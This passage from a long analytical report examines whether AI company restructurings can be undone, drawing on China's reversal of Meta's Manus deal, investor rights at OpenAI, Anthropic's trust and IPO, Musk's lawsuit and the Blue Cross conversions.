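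### What China undid at Manus

China's order against Meta is the closest yet to a forced separation at an AI company. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus, which makes AI agents for tasks such as research and coding, for about $2 billion. Manus started in China and had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, a newsletter article, reports that Meta planned to keep running Manus as an independent business but also began building Manus's technology into the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Manus employees were soon working in Meta's Singapore office.

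China opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus in January. Lv's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus* reports that on April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main state planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the companies to reverse the purchase. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny, notes that the decision was a single sentence with no explanation. It was the first time China had ordered companies to undo a completed deal under its 2021 rules on foreign investment and national security. An antitrust review would have taken longer and required the regulator to have evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons.

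The companies initially had several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, but the separation took longer. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using Manus (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since December 29 (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*). By early September, it was operating under its original founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*).

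Manus was therefore independent about eight months after the purchase, whereas Freedom needed more than three years. China undid the shared management and the links between the two companies' data systems. It is less clear what happened to the Manus technology that Meta had started putting into its chatbots. Meta could delete the code, but its engineers would remember how Manus had solved problems they were also working on.

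Several things made this separation unusually easy. Meta had owned Manus for only four months when the order came, and Manus still had its own product, customers and founders. China also did not have to convince a judge, and it had leverage that an American attorney general lacks. In March it called two of the founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

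Manus is good evidence that a government can separate an AI business from its owner if it acts within months. It is too early to apply Kwoka and Valletti's survival test to the case. The case also provides little evidence about restoring a charity's powers, because China was reversing a change of ownership and had no interest in how Manus governed itself.

Someone also had to finance the separation. Stan reported in June that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion, about half of what Meta had paid for the company six months earlier, to buy it back.

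## How does investors' money limit what can be restored?

Investors can block the return of an old structure even if restoring it wouldn't require moving any equipment or staff. They may hold rights that the company can't change without their votes. A judge with the power to override those rights may hesitate because investors relied on them when they paid for their shares. Even if the law allows the change, a company that will soon need more money has to consider whether investors would still provide it.

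Compensation can settle a dispute over investors' rights, and a clear warning before the sale weakens an investor's claim to have relied on the governance terms, but neither will make anyone invest again.

### Rights that investors have bought

To cap its investors' profits again, OpenAI would have to change its share terms. Under Delaware law, the board and holders of a majority of the shares generally have to approve such a change. If it would hurt one class in particular, that class usually votes separately.

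If the ordinary shares vote as one group and the OpenAI Foundation's stake is now about 22%, restoring a profit cap would require votes from another 28% of the shares, or about 36% of those the Foundation doesn't own. Those shareholders would be voting to lower their own returns. OpenAI could offer them something in exchange, but the more they expect the company to be worth, the more they would want.

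Control rights should be easier to restore by vote. If OpenAI again put its mission first in every decision, investors would keep their full share of any profits. Their losses would depend on how often the directors chose the mission over profit.

### Du Pont and the losses of innocent shareholders

Courts can undo an unlawful transaction without investors' consent, and in merger cases they give little weight to investors' losses. Between 1917 and 1919, the chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors, a major customer for its paints and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled the stake illegal in 1957. The trial judge then let du Pont keep the shares if it passed most of the votes to its own shareholders, because he worried that a sale would depress share prices and leave thousands of innocent du Pont shareholders with large tax bills.

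In 1961, the Supreme Court overruled the trial judge and ordered du Pont to give up the shares. The justices held that private hardship can help a court choose between two effective remedies but can't justify an ineffective one. They doubted that moving the votes to du Pont's shareholders would be effective, because those shareholders would still gain if General Motors favored du Pont. Congress reduced the shareholders' tax bills the following year.

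American agencies still rely on the decision. The United States cited it to the OECD for the principle that a merger remedy protects the public interest, not the violators' private interests. It added that courts should resolve "all doubts as to the remedy" in the government's favor once the government has proved a violation.

The justices' objection to the trial judge's plan also applies to AI companies. Separating votes from profits is a weak safeguard if the people who vote still want the profits. The OpenAI Foundation has its own votes through its Class N stock, but it also owns shares worth well over $100 billion.

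### How corporate and trust law treat reliance

In corporate and trust disputes, the defense of laches can also protect investors. Apart from any fixed time limit, it lets a judge refuse to undo a transaction if the plaintiff waited unreasonably long and the delay harmed the other side. If a plaintiff watches new investors buy shares for three years before suing, a judge may refuse to reverse the deal.

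Good-faith buyers have a further defense. Suppose the directors of Lantern, the imaginary charity from earlier, breach their duties by selling a block of the charity's shares to a friend for a tenth of their value. The friend then sells them at full price to a pension fund that doesn't know about the breach. Lantern can seek money from its directors and the friend, but the pension fund normally keeps the shares. If the fund had known about the breach, a court could make it return them.

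Even when no innocent buyer is involved, Delaware judges are reluctant to unwind a completed merger in a shareholder lawsuit. They can instead award rescissory damages, a sum of money meant to match what the plaintiffs would have had if the court had undone the deal.

A suit to restore a charity's powers would share features of both traditions. An attorney general would be acting for the public, as the government did against du Pont, but the claim would rest on trust and corporate law. The state would have to prove that someone broke the law before a court considered the remedy. California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, so proving this would be hard unless OpenAI had withheld important facts or later broke its commitments.

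### Can investors who were warned claim reliance?

Investors have weak grounds for complaint if the charity uses a power they knew about when they invested. OpenAI warned its early investors that the mission came first, and today's investors can read about the Foundation's powers in the California memorandum.

The price investors paid should reflect the charity's safety powers. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the company could release whatever it liked, and investors expect those powers to reduce the company's value by 5% on average. They would pay $95. If the charity later blocks a product and the share falls to $80, they have lost money, but they bought at a discount because of this risk, so compensation would pay them for it twice.

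Aguilar and Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organizations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company discloses such risks. They argue on behalf of investors, but fuller disclosure would also help the Foundation, because shareholders could not later say that its powers had surprised them.

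Restoring a right that the charity has already given up could take away something investors paid for. Anyone who bought shares after October 2025 paid for uncapped profits, which a new cap would limit. They did have some warning that the deal might not be final, because California reserved its general powers over charities, and Aguilar and Bracy report that the state has confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. But that warning was much less specific than notice that a court might limit returns to a particular multiple. An investor would probably have a good claim to compensation, at least.

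### What a majority of the shares would cost

Restoring a charity's economic position can be extremely expensive. Suppose a charity owns 26% of a company worth $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation in March 2026, and wants 51%. Buying another 25 percentage points would cost 0.25 × $852 billion = $213 billion at that valuation, and buying that many shares would probably push the price up. The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes. It could hardly fund the purchase by selling OpenAI shares, since those are what it would be trying to buy.

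The company could instead issue new shares to the charity for free. For every 100 existing shares, of which the charity owns 26, let the company issue *n* more. The charity reaches 51% when

(26 + *n*) / (100 + *n*) = 0.51,

which gives *n* ≈ 51. The other shareholders still have their 74 shares, but out of 151 instead of 100, so their stake falls from 74% to 49%. If the company's total value stays the same, their holdings drop from about $630 billion to $417 billion. They lose a third of their value, or $213 billion.

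The cost is therefore the same whether the Foundation buys the shares or is issued them for free. The Foundation pays for a purchase, but the other shareholders bear the cost of a free issue, so they would fight it in court. If the Foundation started from its more recent stake of 22%, the cost would be $247 billion.

A charity that only wants control needs neither method, as the Foundation's Class N stock shows. A new class of stock with more votes and no claim on profits would not reduce anyone's dividends, but investors might pay less for shares in a company they could no longer influence.

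### Which investors would a profit cap hurt?

A restored cap on returns would affect investors differently depending on when they bought. Someone who invests when OpenAI is worth $852 billion would reach the original cap of 100 times their investment only if the company were worth more than $85 trillion, over two-thirds of the world's annual economic output. An investor who bought in at $3 billion would have reached it at $300 billion, a valuation OpenAI passed long ago.

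| Company's value when the investor bought | A cap of 100 times applies above | A cap of 10 times applies above |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (an illustrative early investor) | $300 billion | $30 billion |
| $157 billion (October 2024) | $15.7 trillion | $1.57 trillion |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $85.2 trillion | $8.52 trillion |

These figures assume that the company issues no new shares. If new shares halve an investor's percentage, the company has to be worth twice as much before the cap applies.

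The cap may also have been about to rise. Press reports in 2023 described a rule change that would increase it by 20% a year from 2025. A cap of 100 times would then become about 250 times by 2030 and 620 times by 2035. If the company grew more slowly than 20% a year, even an early investor who had hit the cap could eventually fall back below it.

Restoring a cap on returns of 100 times the amount invested would take almost nothing from the newest investors for the charity. The charity would gain mainly from capping early investors, who also have the weakest claim to have relied on uncapped returns, because they accepted a cap when they invested.

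Restoring the caps would create two problems. First, if each share's cap depended on who originally owned it, the cap would limit the returns of anyone who had since bought the share. Otherwise identical shares would also be worth different amounts, so they couldn't trade as one class on a stock exchange. Second, the charity received a much larger ordinary stake when the caps ended. If a court restored the caps and let the charity keep all of that stake, the charity would be compensated twice, so a fair reversal would have to take back some of those shares.

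### November 2023: control without the staff's support

Investors can also influence a company by threatening to stop funding it, which requires no legal right. OpenAI's investors had no vote when the charity's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, but some reportedly looked into suing. OpenAI's strategy chief reportedly told one director, Helen Toner, that voting for the dismissal had violated her duties, although the directors owed those duties to the charity's mission, not to investors.

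Microsoft made a more effective threat by offering jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. It had paid only part of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI, and it already had a license to OpenAI's technology. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many of them also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion.

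Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. It's hard to say how much of this was due to money. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board never gave them a convincing explanation. But nearly everyone who could build the technology the board was supposed to oversee was threatening to leave, and Microsoft's money made that threat credible.

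A court that restored the charity's old powers couldn't order Microsoft to keep investing or prevent it from hiring people who resigned.

### Funding that depended on the restructuring

Investors used their leverage more formally in the next two funding rounds. In October 2024, they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that reportedly let them ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Together, the conditions put $26.6 billion at risk.

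The conditions made delay costly for OpenAI and probably strengthened its argument to the attorneys general that it had to change. But investors did not get everything OpenAI had first proposed. The charity kept its power to appoint directors, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment anyway. Investors seem to have cared more about owning ordinary, uncapped shares than about removing the charity from control. If so, they would resist restoring the caps much more than strengthening the Foundation's oversight.

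Once investors have paid, they also lose the ability to threaten to withhold that money. SoftBank can no longer refuse to fund the 2025 round, but it now owns shares with legal rights attached. If OpenAI had reversed the changes in early 2025, it would have lost funding it had not yet received. Reversing them now would take something from investors who have already paid, and could put off the investors OpenAI needs next.

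OpenAI's need for more money limits what can be restored as much as the money it has already raised. EconoTimes reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier. If revenue stops growing while its computing commitments come due, investors will have more say over its structure.

Investors can also make funding conditional on a company's performance. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for safety reasons and the company missed a target as a result, it could lose funding as well as sales, even though Google, which is also a supplier, has no vote on whether to delay.

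### Where the stock market listings stand

OpenAI is still private. When it announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it had not decided when to list and saw some advantages in staying private, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Altman has since pointed to 2027 for a listing.

Anthropic went public first. It published its filing on October 26, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

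The buyers of Anthropic's shares received very little control. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Anthropic had hoped to sell the shares for $70 to $78 each and got $83. Investors were evidently willing to accept a company they couldn't control, as long as nothing capped their profits. But most of them were betting on founders who have built a very fast-growing business, and they might be less comfortable with a charity that had just won new powers in court.

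A stock market listing makes some reversals harder, because many of the new shareholders would have bought their shares in good faith from earlier holders. A falling share price would also show the cost of any proposal within minutes.

A listing would also let far more shareholders sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. While OpenAI is private, such a case requires 2% of its shares, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Once the company was listed, $2 million worth would be enough. Shareholders who wanted more profit could then sue, as could a small foundation that thought the directors were neglecting the mission.

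OpenAI's structure could change again before any listing. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was hurting the price. The attorneys general could refuse, and Anthropic's sale gives them a good reason to doubt that investors need more control.

The size of that sale also gives Anthropic's board some freedom, at least for a while. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's net proceeds at about $117 billion, including extra shares sold to the underwriters. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year after September 2026, so the proceeds alone would cover that more than one and a half times. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, so it will have to earn or raise far more.

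### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main structural commitment is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust influences Anthropic mainly by using a special share to choose directors. It does not run the company or set its strategy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

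| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, currently four of seven seats | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
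| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic wanted to shield its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that selling more Class A stock doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%. A company can therefore add a strong control right even after years of outside investment, if its investors and board agree. Anthropic had the advantage of adding it before selling shares to the public.

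The founders' extra votes pass to ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in their company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all their directors at once. The Trust would still choose most of the directors.

The Trust has four of the seven board seats, but its power over one of them, the "designated" seat, is limited. If the Trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its occupant without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Without the designated seat, the Trust does not have a majority. Employees who own Anthropic shares would be voting on a choice that could affect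 the value of those shares.

### Who can change the Trust?

From the start, a supermajority of shareholders could amend Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as one of three ways to change it. The trustees and shareholders could also agree on a change, as could the trustees and directors until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, which it now has. The required supermajority was due to increase over time as the company's technology became more powerful.

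The article called the shareholders' power a "failsafe" against the trustees, but critics saw it as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the required percentage, so outsiders could not tell how secure the Trust was. In June 2026, Fortune described the power as a "kill switch" for investors.

The override was not in the company's certificate of incorporation. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the version in force shortly before the listing required the Trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. Any power to remove the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

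The founders' new voting share could change who controls the override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If removing the Trust took 75% of the general vote and the founders' share counted toward it, outside shareholders could never reach 75% alone, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. The founders, with the other 50.1%, would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes. Under those assumptions, the founders could protect the Trust from investors, but they would also be well placed to remove it.

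Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic would then have only the ordinary status of a public benefit corporation.

The OpenAI Foundation is better protected in this respect. It is a charity supervised by two attorneys general, and its own board decides whether to give up its Class N stock. By contrast, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's designers as saying the company and certain long-term shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. Those shareholders have a financial interest in the company, so they may not object if the Trust becomes weaker.

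## Who can force a reversal, and how long do they have?

Very few people can ask a court to restore a charity's control of a company. Members of the public can't, even if the charity exists to serve them, and donors usually can't either. State attorneys general have the clearest right to sue, and in California they have ten years to do it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued as a donor to undo its restructuring. He lost in May 2026 because he sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

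### Who can sue over a charity?

A plaintiff needs standing, a legal interest that entitles them to bring the claim. Courts are strict about standing in charity cases because anyone could otherwise sue a charity whose beneficiaries are "all of humanity." A California statute lists who may sue for breach of a charitable trust, which means misusing property that the law reserves for a charitable purpose. It allows suits by the charity, its directors and officers, anyone with a contractual or property right in the assets, and the attorney general. The attorney general may also allow a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf.

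Fewer people can seek a director's removal. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court filing that California allows only another director, a minimum number of the charity's members or the attorney general to ask for it.

The OpenAI Foundation's board is unlikely to sue over a restructuring that it agreed to, especially as most of its directors also sit on the company's board. But under California law, a single director could sue alone. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses their seat after suing can continue the case, so a hostile majority couldn't end it by voting the director out. However, a court might apply Delaware law instead, because the Foundation is incorporated there.

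Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, but winning would not return anything the charity gave up. The Foundation holds far more than the 2% required to sue, so it could bring such a case against the directors it appointed, though replacing them would be quicker.

A donor normally gives up all rights over a gift. The main exception is a gift with conditions attached. In 2005, a California appeals court let a foundation that had given $1 million for a professorship at UCLA sue over whether the university had kept to the terms.

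Everyone else can only ask the authorities to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI sent the attorney general a detailed reply, but the petitioners had no right to a decision.

The limits on standing protect charities from lawsuits by cranks and business rivals. Musk owns a competing AI company, so his case illustrates why a state might want these limits. But they leave enforcement to one or two public officials, and a serious breach may go unchallenged if those officials are too busy or too cautious to act.

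### How long does each plaintiff have?

American merger law sets no deadline for the government to sue. The Department of Justice sued over du Pont's stake in General Motors three decades after du Pont started buying the shares. Private plaintiffs have four years to claim damages, and judges use the same period as a rough guide when a private plaintiff asks them to undo a merger. Steves and Sons sued JELD-WEN about three years and eight months after the merger it challenged.

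Claims about charities have deadlines. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and California's attorney general has ten years from the date the claim arises. Delaware judges would probably apply laches, a defense based on unreasonable delay, with three years as the usual guide. They might be more lenient toward an official acting for the public.

| Event at OpenAI | Three-year limit ends | California attorney general's limit ends |
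|---|---|---|
| Creation of the for-profit arm, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft's $10 billion investment, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

Each period in the table is assumed to have begun on the day of the event, but a plaintiff who could not reasonably have known about a breach may have longer to sue.

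Deadlines are hard to apply when a charity loses control gradually. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to Lantern, the imaginary charity from earlier, on the condition that it always controls its AI company. In 2020, Lantern lets in outside investors but keeps control. In 2024, it gives up control. If the donor sues in 2020, a judge may say that she hasn't lost anything yet. If she waits until 2024, Lantern can argue that the breach began in 2020 and that her three-year deadline to sue has passed. The outcome of Musk's case depended on a similar question.

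### Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 but withdrew the case that June. He sued again in federal court in August, with 26 claims. That November, he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit before the trial. Like a hold-separate order in a merger case, the injunction would have kept the old arrangement in place while the court decided whether the change was legal.

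On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Musk had no written gift agreement, so he had to show from other evidence that his donations had created a charitable trust. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, the judge called that question a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. There was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

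The judge still took the underlying complaint seriously. Fortune (2025) reported her view that, if the donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Local News Matters quoted her agreeing that using public money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". She offered to hold an early trial on the trust claim in the fall of 2025, because the whole case might not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

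The trial began on April 27, 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its recapitalization, so Musk was trying to reverse a finished transaction. He was partly responsible for the timing, because he did not ask the judge to stop the revised plan after OpenAI disclosed it in September 2025.

Musk had also asked California's attorney general to make him a relator, but the office refused in April 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes a letter in which Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy, wrote that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use". The concern was reasonable, because a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome and Musk's group had offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets two months before the refusal. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that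 the office declined to reconsider when Musk's lawyers asked again.

On May 1, 2025, the judge dismissed Musk's claims on the charity's behalf because he lacked standing. He could still sue over his own donations, but those claims depended on what OpenAI had promised him, and the rights he wanted to restore belonged to the charity.

### What Musk wanted the court to undo

In January 2026, Musk told the court he wanted money. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had multiplied the company's value by the charity's share, then by the portion of the charity's value he attributed to Musk's contributions. For illustration, if the company were worth $500 billion, the charity's share were 50% and Musk deserved credit for half of that, the result would be $125 billion. Wazzan's actual total, including Microsoft's gains, was up to about $134 billion. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150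 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives a higher figure for the damages sought.

According to OpenAI, the January plan would have made the charity pay Musk. That would have been an odd way to repair an injury to the charity, and it supported Noble's concern about Musk's motives.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, promised not to seek any remedy that benefited him personally and asked for five orders:

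1. OpenAI would have to honor its founding commitments to safety and open research. The court would keep the power to enforce this whenever a product release, fundraising round or corporate deal affected those commitments.
2. Altman would lose his seat on the charity's board, and he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lose their jobs at the company.
3. Both men would give the charity their shares and any other personal gains from the for-profit business. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion.
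4. Others who had profited at the charity's expense, including Microsoft, would return their gains to the charity.
5. The court would unwind the restructuring and make OpenAI a genuine charity again.

The fifth order would have gone well beyond restoring the structure of early 2025, which already included a for-profit arm with outside investors. Musk's lawyers described the goal as a charity "that operates as the nonprofit it was intended to be", but they did not explain what would happen to investors' shares or to OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and its other suppliers.

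Precedents from merger law include JELD-WEN's sale of its door factory and the Idaho hospital system that had to give up a medical practice. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that states and private plaintiffs can ask for a divestiture. California had sued the day after the FTC approved a supermarket merger with conditions, so the FTC's approval did not prevent a state from trying to undo the deal.

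The merger cases show that courts can order a separation after closing, but they are a weak guide to who can sue to reverse a governance change. Antitrust law lets private parties threatened with harm from an illegal merger seek an injunction, while charity law mostly leaves enforcement to public officials. In *American Stores*, the Supreme Court also noted that laches, a defense based on unreasonable delay, could defeat a late private challenge.

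### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI replied three days later that Musk had changed his case on the eve of trial. It argued that recovering money for the charity meant suing on the charity's behalf, which the judge had already ruled Musk couldn't do. It also said Musk had no evidence for the new claim. Wazzan had not worked out what Altman, Brockman or any other part of OpenAI might owe. He had testified that all the gains he calculated for OpenAI belonged to the charity, and money the charity already had could not be returned to it.

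OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to seek Altman's removal, because he was a former donor and former director. Musk had cited two cases in which California courts removed a charity's directors, but the attorney general had brought both.

OpenAI called the request for continuing court supervision unworkable because a federal judge would have to review the company's business decisions indefinitely. Conduct remedies in merger cases have the same weakness. A judge with hundreds of other cases would probably find it especially hard to decide whether a new model met a founding promise to put safety first.

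OpenAI's arguments against unwinding the recapitalization were mixed. It noted that the attorneys general had reviewed the deal for over a year, and that Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings. Musk's lead trial lawyer had also told the judge that the role of the attorneys general had nothing to do with the case. These were good reasons to reject such a late request. Swift (2025) reports that OpenAI had already accused Musk of trying to "usurp" the two states' authority.

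OpenAI also argued that unwinding the deal after six months would disrupt the many parties who had made plans based on it. Six months is very short by the standards of merger law. But OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, before Musk asked in April for the recapitalization to be unwound. The investors in that round knew about the lawsuit but had less warning that it might threaten their shares.

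### The verdict on timing

The judge split the trial into two phases, one on liability and one on remedies. She would decide the remedies herself, and the jury's verdict on liability was only advisory. By the end of the first phase, the jury had to consider claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit it would be unfair to keep) against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.

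Musk's lawyers relied on his 2015 messages with Altman. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that when Altman asked him for $30 million, Musk replied that they should discuss governance first, and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Altman later described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit. The defense argued that these exchanges were too vague to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent Musk's money long before he sued.

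Musk filed the federal case on August 5, 2024, so events before August 5, 2021, were too old to sue over unless he had a good reason for not knowing about them. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) sets out each side's timeline. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it created the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The judge had twice refused to end the case on this point before trial because the dates depended on disputed facts.

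On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims. She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the breach.

The jury's verdict concerned only timing, so the court did not rule on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether anyone enriched themselves unfairly. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive and said that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor.

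Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Appeals there often take more than a year. Goldman reports that the judge expected him to struggle, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The advisory jury also makes the appeal more unusual. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), law professor Shari Diamond says an advisory verdict can make the outcome seem more legitimate but technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court would review the judge's decision instead.

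Even if Musk wins the appeal, he will probably need another trial to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI breached it. He would then have to persuade a judge to undo a restructuring that would by then be at least two years old. The verdict doesn't prevent California or Delaware from suing, since each state has its own right to enforce the charity's purpose.

### Blue Cross of California

Two earlier disputes are closer to OpenAI's situation than most merger cases, because each involved a charity that had moved its business into a company and sold shares to the public. In both cases, regulators recovered large sums years after allowing that transfer, but neither charity got its business back.

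In 1993, Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a new company, WellPoint Health Networks. It sold about 20% of WellPoint's shares to investors and kept the rest. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, let Blue Cross do this without giving anything to charity, because Blue Cross described the change as a reorganization and was still a nonprofit itself.

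Consumer groups and state legislators argued that Blue Cross had moved charitable assets into an ordinary business and owed the public the full value of those assets. The department came to agree under a new commissioner. Blue Cross first offered about $100 million, but the 1996 settlement was worth more than $3 billion.

The money went to two new charities, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. The HealthCare Foundation received most of the shares in WellPoint, a large health insurer, but it had to sell them over time and pass 80% of the proceeds to the Endowment. The foundation was briefly WellPoint's majority owner, but agreements with the company limited how it could vote its shares, so it had little say in how the insurer was run.

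The department had more leverage than an attorney general has over an AI company. It licensed WellPoint's health plans, and the company needed its approval for major transactions, so Blue Cross could not wait out the dispute if it wanted to keep restructuring.

### Blue Cross of Missouri

Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri did much the same in 1994, when it moved much of its business into a company called RightCHOICE Managed Care and sold about 20% of the shares to the public. The state's insurance department approved the plan, but officials later argued that the nonprofit was operating for private profit and owed its assets to the public.

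In 1996, the insurer sued the state's insurance director and attorney general, asking a judge to declare the reorganization lawful. That December, the judge instead ruled that the insurer had exceeded its authority as a nonprofit. After an appeals court also sided with the state in August 1998, the parties agreed on the outline of a settlement, which took another two years to complete.

In November 2000, the new Missouri Foundation for Health received about 80% of RightCHOICE's shares. As in California, the foundation had to sell most of them and accept limits on its votes, partly because the national association that owns the Blue Cross brand restricts how much control one shareholder can have over an insurer that uses the name. RightCHOICE could have lost the brand if the foundation had kept control. Microsoft's license could create a similar obstacle at OpenAI.

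WellPoint, which Blue Cross of California had created, bought RightCHOICE in 2002. The Missouri foundation ended up with an endowment of close to $1 billion, and WellPoint now owned the business that a Missouri charity had once run.

| | Blue Cross of California | Blue Cross of Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Business moved into a company | 1993 | 1994 |
| Who acted | Health plan regulator, under pressure from consumer groups and legislators | Insurance director and attorney general, after the insurer sued them |
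| Settlement completed | 1996 | 2000 |
| What the public received | More than $3 billion for two foundations | About 80% of the company's shares for one foundation |
| Did a charity regain control? | No | No |

Both recoveries were possible because the charities had kept about 80% of the shares. The states could transfer those shares to new foundations without taking anything from the investors who had bought the other 20%. OpenAI's charity has a much smaller stake, so a state restoring the charity's claim to profits above the caps would have to take value from other shareholders.

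Money was also a better substitute in the Blue Cross cases than it is for the control over AI that OpenAI's charity gave up. The insurers' charitable purpose was to help people get health care, and foundations can use the proceeds of a share sale to pay for clinics and other health services.

### What could the attorneys general still do about OpenAI?

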